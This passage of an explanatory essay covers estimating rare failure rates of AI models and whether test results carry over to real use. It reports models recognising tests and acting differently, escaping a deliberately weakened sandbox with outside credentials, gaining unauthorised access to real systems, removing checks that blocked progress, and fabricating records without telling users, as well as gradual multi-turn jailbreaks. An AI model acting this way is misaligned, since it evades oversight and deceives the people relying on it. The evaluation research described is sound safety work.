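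Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

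The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer can use such forecasts to see that risk is growing, but a single forecast is weak evidence that a release will be safe.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a model's output probabilities give this directly, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though they caution that these choices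 may not reflect how the model would behave in open-ended situations.

Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only "slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic. Their longest forecasts, which estimated the chance of at least one harmful answer, went from 100 queries to 500,000, a factor of 5,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and their data don't show that the curve keeps its shape that far out.

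### Making failures more common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer *x* in the sample counts as *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*) failures, where *P*(*x*) is the answer's probability under the real model and *R*(*x*) is its probability under the altered one.

If the real model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it once in ten, the evaluator will see it about 50 times in 500 answers from the altered model. She weights each occurrence by the ratio of the two rates, 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so her estimate of the real model's failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 13% of that rate. She would need more than 500,000 answers from the real model to get the same precision.

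This works so well because there is only one harmful answer and the altered model produces it often. Suppose instead that there are two, each with probability 1 in 20,000 under the real model, and that the alteration raises the first to 1 in 10 but the second only to 1 in 10,000. The evaluator's estimate is still right on average, but in about 95% of tests of 500 answers, the second harmful answer never appears and the estimate comes out near half the true rate. In most of the other tests, it appears once, counts as half a failure, and pushes the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

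Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They made the altered versions by steering, or adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations while it writes. To keep each version close to the original, they could blend the two or return to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. This reduction is useful but much smaller than in the idealised example, presumably because harmful answers vary widely and steering makes some more common than others.

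Angell and colleagues gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around its safety training. The responses they sampled directly are a reason for caution about ordinary safety tests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
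| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two models at the top look equally safe when each request gets one answer, but not when each gets 10,000. Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the next user's wording, so they also estimated risk across many wordings. They could predict fairly well from 30% of the rephrased requests how likely the other 70% were to include a very risky one.

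The method is harder to check for the rarest failures, where it matters most. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request, but left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of direct sampling could confirm.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) search for rare outputs without building an altered model. They start from one text, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result by a rule that favours the unusual property they are looking for. They then combine runs with different degrees of bias and correct for that bias. They tested the method on a harmless property, measuring how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes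 text that is very hard to read. With the same number of generated words as 4.2 million direct samples, they reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did. The extreme texts were mostly repetition, with one syllable repeated dozens of times, which suggests that they could be filtered out with little computation.

Some estimates for the rarest texts still changed substantially when the researchers ran the process longer. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to failure. Readability has such a score, but it is less obvious how to measure how close a text is to leaking a payroll file.

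### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting turns one very rare event into several less rare ones. Imagine that the assistant leaks the payroll file only if it opens the payroll folder, then attaches the file to a draft, then addresses the draft to a client, and then sends it without asking. If each step follows from the one before in a tenth of cases, the leak has a probability of

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

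The evaluator starts 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 or so in which the assistant opens the folder. She makes ten copies of each, continues each copy separately to the next step, and repeats the process. With about 4,000 partial runs, she can estimate the leak's probability with a typical error of about 19%, provided that the copies then behave differently from each other. Direct sampling would take nearly 280,000 complete runs to reach the same precision. But if the assistant can also leak the figures by pasting them into a chat without opening the folder, her estimate doesn't include those leaks.

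Liu and colleagues apply the idea to a single answer as the model writes it. At several points, they use the model's internal activations to group unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in a failure. They copy answers in small groups, drop some from large ones, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they form the groups, and report that it beats direct sampling on safety-related tasks with both small and large models. They calculate that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 by direct sampling takes on the order of a million samples. As the example of the two harmful answers showed, an estimate that is right on average can still be too low in most tests. Good grouping reduces that risk, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the grouping will be good.

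Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, provide an unusual check of rare-event estimates against known answers. They asked how often a random input makes a language model choose a particular next word or word fragment, using models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial system. Earlier researchers had run more than four billion random inputs through these models, so the true probabilities were known fairly well even for events as rare as one in a billion.

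The methods that search for inputs often found none that triggered the event and returned an estimate of zero. An earlier method that works on the models' internal activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies splitting to those activations, was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates. If an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system, evaluators might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. They should be especially careful with an estimate of zero, because it may only mean that the search failed.

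Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the failure rate instead of estimating the rate itself. Their program searches the possible answers to one request, starting with those that look most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. For one request to a small Llama model, direct sampling with the same computing budget could show only that the failure rate was between zero and 5.2%. Nazeri and colleagues proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million. Their method can show that a model is not perfectly safe, but it can't show that failures are rare, because the search leaves most possible answers unexplored.

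### When the shortcuts can be trusted

All of these methods need a judge, usually a program, to recognise failures. If the judge recognises only a share *s* of failures, *n* trials with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(*sn*) instead of 3/*n*. If the judge misses nine failures in ten, 3,000 trials in which it detects none rule out only failure rates above 1%.

False alarms cause the opposite problem by making failures look more common than they are. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a million answers will produce about one real failure and 1,000 false alarms. More efficient sampling doesn't help, because it only estimates how often the judge flags an answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that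 evade the judges. Nazeri and colleagues' proofs also depend on the judge, which in several of their experiments was a list of forbidden words.

The evaluator must also know what inputs the system will receive. Suppose that a share *u* of real uses are of a kind that the test population leaves out. The evaluator knows nothing about the failure rate on those uses, so the overall rate could be as high as

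(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

If *u* is 1 in 1,000, no number of clean trials can bring this limit below 1 in 1,000. Forecasts based on the highest elicitation probabilities have the same problem. Jones and colleagues study larger numbers of queries of the same kind, not distribution shift, and note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Even with the right inputs, the rarest failures may have nothing in common with the near-failures in the test. An assistant might leak files only when a spreadsheet contains a certain hidden instruction, which happens in one task in a million. A test of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly contain no such spreadsheet. Its ten highest elicitation probabilities would come from other weaknesses, so a curve through them would carry no information about this one. Extrapolation works when failures become gradually more likely from one query to the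 next, as they seem to for requests a model has learned to refuse, but it is much less reliable for faults with a specific trigger.

The published experiments with these shortcuts mostly concern single answers. For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user and multiplying the correction factors from each turn. If an agent's task has 50 steps and the altered model's probabilities differ from the real model's by a factor of only 1.5 at each step, the combined factor can exceed 600 million, so a handful of runs could determine the whole estimate. Splitting may suit agents better, because evaluators can save a run partway through and continue it several times. But this works only if they can also return the files, websites and people the agent has been dealing with to the state they were in at that point.

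## Whether behaviour under test carries over to use

Suppose the employer pays for three million trials of her assistant and it never leaks a file. She can rule out a leak rate above one in a million, but only for situations like those in the trials, and only if the assistant behaves at work as it did in the test. Either condition can fail after release, because the work may include situations that the test left out, people may change what they do in response to the assistant, or the assistant may have recognised the test and behaved differently in it.

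### When the situations differ

There is a simple limit on how much damage a change of situations can do. Give every outcome a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the failure the employer fears). Write *T* for the distribution of situations in the test and *U* for the distribution in use. The total variation distance *D* between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of situations *S*:

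*D* = max | *T*(*S*) − *U*(*S*) |

If the system behaves the same way whenever it meets the same situation, then

average loss in use ≤ average loss in the test + *D*

Some situations are less likely in use than in testing, and others are more likely. *D* is the total probability that moves from the first group to the second. At worst, all of it moves from situations with a loss of 0 to situations with a loss of 1, which raises the average loss by *D*.

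The assistant that always succeeds at letters and always fails at accounts is such a worst case. Accounts make up 3% of the work in one office and 20% in another, so *D* is 17 percentage points, and the assistant's success rate is exactly 17 points lower in the second office. The hospital's classifier does better than the worst case. If the archive has only scans from the old machine and 30% of next year's scans come from the new one, the bound allows the error rate to rise from 4% to 34%, but it rises only to 8.8% because the classifier still gets most of the new scans right.

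For rare failures, even a tiny *D* is a problem, because no number of clean trials can rule out failures in untested uses. If 0.1% of the assistant's tasks involve a payroll program that the test left out, a measured leak rate of one in a million can't show that the rate in use is below one in a thousand, because all of those tasks might leak. Over a million tasks, the employer might see anywhere from about one leak to about a thousand.

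Even millions more trials of the old kind would hardly lower the limit on the overall leak rate. But 3,000 trials with the payroll program, all without a leak, would show with 95% confidence that it causes leaks less than once in 1,000 tasks, and the overall limit would drop to about two in a million.

To place them well, the employer has to know that the office uses a payroll program. Nobody can calculate *D* from the test alone, and *D* tends to grow with the system. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation.

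### When people adapt to the system

The bound assumes a fixed pattern of use, but how people use a system can depend on the system. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to give dangerous instructions. Users who don't know that wording will almost never find it. If one of them does and posts it online, everyone who wants the instructions can use it, and the failure rate among them goes from one in a million to nearly 100% without any change in the model.

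Well-meaning users adapt too. If 10 of every 1,000 letters an assistant writes contain a serious error and the staff catch nine of them, one goes out. After some months of good letters, the staff may read less carefully and catch only two, so that eight go out, although a test of the assistant would give the same result as before.

People also adapt within a single conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. A single prompt is often not enough to tell. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an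 attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each of the user's questions may look harmless unless it is read with the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. This imitates real use better than a fixed list of prompts does, though the simulated users are not a random sample of real ones. The tested model fails if any of its answers in the conversation is inappropriate, which makes failure rates hard to compare with those from single prompts. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 2% of single-prompt tests and 18% of ten-answer conversations, even if the user never escalated.

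Extra chances to fail don't explain everything. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives results for 15 models under both single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations, which six or seven independent chances could produce. But Amazon's three Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%, though its rate on single prompts was relatively high. A customer who ranked the models by their single-prompt results would have put several in the wrong order for conversations.

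Cisco used 2,006 single prompts per model but only 1,456 conversations in all, or about 97 per model if it spread them evenly. That is plenty to establish a gap of 55 points, but too few to show that Nova 2 Lite is safer than the Claude models, which failed 11% to 16% of the time. The results also depended on the settings. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its failure rate in conversations, from 88%.

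Even within one type of test, a new model can be safer than its predecessor on some topics and less safe on others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report published with the model, it did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Whether it is safer in use depends on how often people bring up each topic and how much harm each could lead to.

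Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from production, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses. This gives every model the same realistic tasks, but the earlier part of each conversation contains people's reactions to an older model, so the test can't show how they would have behaved with the new one. OpenAI also warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can allow a model to detect that its environment is artificial.

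### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Evaluators can't correct for it by adding the cases their test is missing, as the hospital can by adding scans from the new machine, because any case they add becomes part of a test. If the model recognises the added cases as tests too, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

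Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of test items and never fails on those, and fails on the rest at the same rate *f* as in use. The measured failure rate is then

(1 − *a*)*f*

If *a* is 43%, the true rate is about 1.75 times the measured one. If *a* is 99%, it is 100 times the measured one, and the ratio is the same after a thousand trials as after a billion. Recognition could also lower the measured rate more than the formula implies, if models recognise mainly the items that would otherwise make them fail. Tests of serious misbehaviour often contain an unusual temptation, which may be what lets models recognise them as tests.

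A model's failure rates under test and in use can differ by at most *D*, the total variation distance between test and real situations. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, the best possible guesser identifies them correctly (1 + *D*)/2 of the time. So if a model guesses right 90% of the time, *D* is at least 0.8, and the bound allows almost any failure rate in use. But the bound is a worst case, and a model that can tell test from use may not act on it.

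*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the latest figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5.

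These percentages count only the transcripts in which the judge thought that recognising the test had shaped the model's choices. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but did nothing about it would score 5 or less, so the share of tests recognised could be much higher. But the judge may sometimes see a connection that isn't there. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. This is fair, since a choice shaped by awareness could be anything from hiding a bad intention to remarking that the scenario looks artificial.

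Another Anthropic test gives some indirect evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model could solve most of them only by escaping.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
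|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |

Mythos 5.2 escaped less often than Mythos 5.1, and most of that improvement probably has a cause other than better recognition of tests. By the formula above, a rise in *a* from 35% to 43% would reduce Mythos 5.1's rate only from 21% to about 18%. Opus 5.5 also had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 but escaped about a sixth as often. However, the awareness scores come from the audit and could be different in the sandbox.

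Researchers also count how often models say they suspect a test, which is easier to measure. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models, and that Mythos 5.2 did it more than any other recent Claude model. But different measures can disagree, and the *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion than its predecessors by one measure and less by another. Anthropic believed the second measure, from the auditing tool Petri, to be wrong.

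A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning this in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined open models that almost never mentioned being in a test. In three of them, shifting the internal activity towards the pattern typical of tests made such mentions more frequent. The pattern therefore influences the models' output, but the strength of the effect varies between models, and according to the paper, large shifts can damage a model's general performance.

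A model that recognises a test may behave worse in it than in use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reason about the test itself, a habit OpenAI calls metagaming, heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is about helps explain the gap. For instance, a model might take a warning in an artificial task for an obstacle it is supposed to get past. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing models, even though it underestimated how often they heeded warnings in production.

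To measure the effect directly, researchers can weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries this on a model with a planted behaviour: it produces a marker when a situation looks like a test. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because deployed models can also be tested. Shifting the model's internal activity worked less well than either kind of evaluation instruction.

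The marker let the researchers check whether they had suppressed the model's recognition of the test. An ordinary model has no marker, so if its behaviour stays the same after a change meant to suppress recognition, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model behaves consistently or still recognises the test. If the model behaves worse, the change may have damaged it. To check, the evaluator would have to compare the effect with that of a change of the same size that has nothing to do with testing.

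### What a clean assessment should change

NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching. The confidence a clean result deserves then depends on how likely the assessment was to reveal a problem if one existed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this form. It claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) that is present across contexts and unknown to the company. Three of the supporting claims help set the prior, the probability before the assessment. They concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the specific training of the current models. The fourth rests on the assessment itself, and the report acknowledges a limitation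 here, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Write *h* for the prior probability of a hidden problem and *d* for the detection rate, the chance that the assessment finds such a problem. If a sound model always passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden problem after a clean result:

*h*(1 − *d*) / ( *h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h* )

With a prior of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, this is 0.02/0.97, or about 2%.

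| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

The first row is close to an objection that the blogger nostalgebraist made to the system card of Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive. If so, the clean result is no evidence against deception. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card. In terms of the formula, nearly all of it came from the prior.

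Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. If a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden problem, and two tests each have an independent 60% chance of detecting it, passing both lowers the probability of a problem to about 0.8%. But if both tests miss the same problems because the model recognises both as tests, passing the second leaves the probability at the 2.1% reached after the first. A developer with ten clean tests should therefore ask whether a single cause could explain all ten results.

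Outside review has the same limits if it relies on the same evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in a relatively lightweight review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based solely on the report's text. Such a review can find a bad inference, but it does not test the models again. Outside evaluators who do test models may have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, while a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator with less time will presumably find fewer problems, so a clean result after a short test should count for less.

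### How anyone could know the detection rate

Researchers can measure the detection rate by training hidden faults into some models, giving the models to auditors who don't know what the faults are, and counting how many the auditors find. They should also include sound models, to see how often the auditors report a fault that doesn't exist.

Suppose the auditors find 12 of 20 planted faults. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but its 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%, so if an audit finds nothing, a 5% prior probability of a fault could fall to between about 1% and 3.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%, the auditors would have to find 59 out of 59 planted faults. Training 59 faulty versions may be affordable for small models, but it would be very expensive for a company's largest model.

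The result also applies only to faults like the planted ones. Researchers can plant only faults they think of. A fault trained into a model quickly may be cruder, and so easier to find, than one that arose gradually in ordinary training, or it may be harder to find if the researchers took trouble to hide it. Nobody has a list of the hidden problems that models might really have, so researchers can't pick faults to plant by sampling from it at random. This is the same problem as in premise 2, where there is no population of tasks to sample from.

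Another approach, which ecologists use to count fish, compares two searches. If tests find 30 problems, monitoring of real use finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, then the tests found 12 of the 20 that monitoring found independently. This again suggests a detection rate of 60%, and a total of about 50 problems. The estimate is too optimistic if both searches miss the same problems, such as those a model conceals from everyone.

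OpenAI has what such a comparison needs. It runs fixed tests, monitors real use, and gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. Comparing the auditors' findings with the fixed tests' results reveals problems that the fixed tests missed, but not how many problems both missed.

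### Failures that ordinary tests do find

Defenders of testing can reply that it has found many failures, some of them serious, in models that can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, which the company found by reviewing transcripts of its tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a later report, from October, on unintended actions in evaluations and internal use. The models evidently didn't always behave well under test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

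Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative about behaviour in other settings. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it.

The reply shows that evaluation awareness hasn't made tests worthless, but it doesn't establish a high detection rate, because a count of the failures found doesn't show how many the tests missed. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly say that evaluations can establish lower bounds on abilities but not upper ones. The failures found so far are also mostly easy to see in a transcript, such as an agent breaking a rule to finish its task. A model that concealed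 a problem would leave less to find, so the detection rate for careless rule-breaking can't be assumed to hold for deliberate concealment. The difference matters most if developers would have no chance to correct the first serious failure in use.

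## When a system can be made safe by trial and error

Developers of most products can correct their first serious failures, and after enough repairs a product may be very safe, even though no test before release could have shown that it would be. The employer could accept all the limits of testing described in the previous sections and still let her staff use the assistant and report its mistakes. Whether that is a good plan depends on what kind of mistakes the assistant makes.

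### What trial and error needs

Trial and error can make a system safe only if people can notice a failure, trace it to a cause, survive it, correct it, and learn something from it that applies to the next version. Suppose the assistant puts the wrong date in a meeting invitation. The staff notice when somebody turns up on the wrong day, and they can see from the request that the assistant confused the day with the month. The mistake does no serious harm, the developer can still change the assistant, and the lesson remains useful because the next version will also have to read dates.

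A leaked payroll file is a worse case. The client who receives it may not report it, and the leak can't be undone once the client has seen the salaries. If the developer can't tell why the model attached the file, they can only train it on similar cases and hope that this helps.

Even when people can notice and repair a fault, failures pile up in the meantime. If staff notice a share *s* of failures, they will on average notice the first one after 1/*s* failures. If there are *r* failures a day and the repair takes *T* days, the expected number of failures before the repair is about

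1/*s* + *rT*

Suppose 10,000 offices each give the assistant 1,000 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 triggers the fault. That makes 100 failures a day. If staff notice one failure in ten, about 10 will have occurred by the time they notice one, and another 1,400 will occur during a two-week repair. A total of 1,410 failures may be tolerable if the fault affects dates, but not if it affects payroll files. With only 100 offices, the total would be about 24.

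### Aircraft, medicines, space probes and reactors

Trial and error works well for aircraft. A crash is hard to overlook, investigators can usually work out the cause from the wreckage and the flight recorders, and other aircraft of the same type have the same parts, so airlines know what to repair. Although a crash may kill the passengers, the industry survives and can learn from it. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg noted in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that a jet engine is also small enough for engineers to build a full-scale prototype and find many of the faults by testing it.

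Medicines are similar in some ways. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how drugs are tested first in test tubes, then in animals and then in people, with each stage predicting the next reasonably well. But the harm is often hard to notice. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. If the side effect is a condition that is already common, like a heart attack, doctors may see many cases after the drug's release without connecting them to it, unless someone compares the patients with similar people who didn't take it.

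Errors are much harder to correct on space probes. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers had planned to correct errors by changing the software remotely, but the lander could no longer receive signals from Earth.

In 1993 NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Propellant most likely leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and later exploded, but nobody could examine the wreckage to confirm this. A vacuum chamber on Earth can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. NASA survived the loss and could use the suspected cause in designing later probes, but each of those was a different machine on a different mission.

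Reactors fall in between. Engineers can correct many faults in a running plant, and they could learn from the serious failure at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that overheated in 1979. But Weinberg points out that nobody builds a full-scale prototype of a large breeder reactor or a dam to see how it fails. Such structures may be in service for as long as 100 years, so it would make little sense to wait for one to show its weaknesses before starting on the next. A good record may also be poor evidence of how a reactor will behave under a rare combination of conditions, since reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for years before one exploded in 1986.

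Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, ask why risky civilian technologies in the United States had produced close calls but no catastrophe. They raise the possibilities that the country was lucky and that deliberate precautions helped. The absence of catastrophes is consistent with both. Close calls are more informative, because engineers can find out which precaution kept each one from becoming a catastrophe and how near that precaution came to failing.

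### Weinberg's eight billion mice

Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that people can ask of science but that science can't answer. His best-known example concerns the genetic effects of weak radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the population, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg gives the number of mice needed to check this directly.

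| Dose | Expected rise in mutations | Confidence | Mice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 millirems | 0.5% | 60% | 195 million |
| 150 millirems | 0.5% | 95% | 8 billion |
| 5 rems | 17% | 95% | about 10 million |

Weinberg's numbers are reasonable. The number of mice needed grows with the square of how many standard errors above zero the result must be. For a one-sided test, this is 0.253 at 60% confidence and 1.645 at 95%, so the higher confidence level takes 42 times as many mice. Weinberg's two figures for the lower dose differ by a factor of 41. He doesn't state the normal mutation rate, but if half the mice are unexposed controls, 8 billion is right for a rate of about one detectable mutation in 18,500 mice. If anything, 8 billion is too few, because an experiment of that size would miss a real effect of 0.5% half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 18 billion mice.

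The number of mice needed depends heavily on whether the effect is proportional to the dose. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that at low doses the effect grows with the square of the dose. If so, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%, and the experiment would need 40,000 times as many mice. Anyone who sets a limit for weak radiation has to extrapolate from strong radiation, because the experiment that could directly confirm the extrapolation is too large to run.

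Weinberg makes the same point about reactors. If a catastrophic accident has a probability of one in ten million per reactor per year, 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years to produce one on average. By the 3/*n* bound, the same reactors would have to run for about 30,000 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. He finds such calculations suspect, partly because nobody can prove they have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

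A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, accepts Weinberg's distinction but objects that he mixes questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. An experiment with 8 billion mice will never be practical, but a better understanding of how radiation damages cells might one day make it unnecessary. Until then, Weinberg wants people to settle such questions in something like a licensing hearing, where experts with opposing views face cross-examination. A hearing can be a good way to reach a decision, but it doesn't produce the missing data.

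### Wildavsky's defence of error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opposed the rule that nobody should use a technology until its makers have proved it safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote a few days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argues that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of anything are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the bugs. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because somebody has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another, which leaves less money for dealing with dangers that nobody foresaw.

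Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a choice between anticipation (preventing harm beforehand) and resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). He thinks resilience is usually better. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes the process he has in mind as one in which very many people make small forays into the unknown, some get hurt, and everyone else learns what to avoid.

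Part of his case is that risk-taking makes societies richer and that richer societies are healthier. Martin Katzman, in the Cato Institute's *Book Reviews*, thinks this is true on average but not necessarily for each further increase in wealth. He notes that Utah was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy. He also suggests that anticipation works for familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic. With unfamiliar ones, people can't foresee what will go wrong, so they may do better to prepare for recovery. This leaves out unfamiliar technologies whose failures people can't recover from, and neither strategy looks promising for those.

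Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In the letter, he says he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with many sources of energy can cope with the failure of one. He also sees the problem that arises when trials are too dangerous: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He takes this as a reason to be suspicious of anticipation, since people can imagine endless dangers that will never occur. But if some of those dangers were real, people would have to rely on theory to deal with them.

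The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. He defines these as risks that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI system with an enormous intellectual advantage over people. Because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error, he argues, people have to foresee the danger and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

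Bostrom and Wildavsky disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom counts Chernobyl among the disasters that people learned from by trial and error, and Wildavsky's argument assumes that someone survives to learn. Nobody can learn from an extinction, but people can learn about existential risks from smaller failures of the same technology, and sometimes theory is enough. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know from theory that this was physically impossible.

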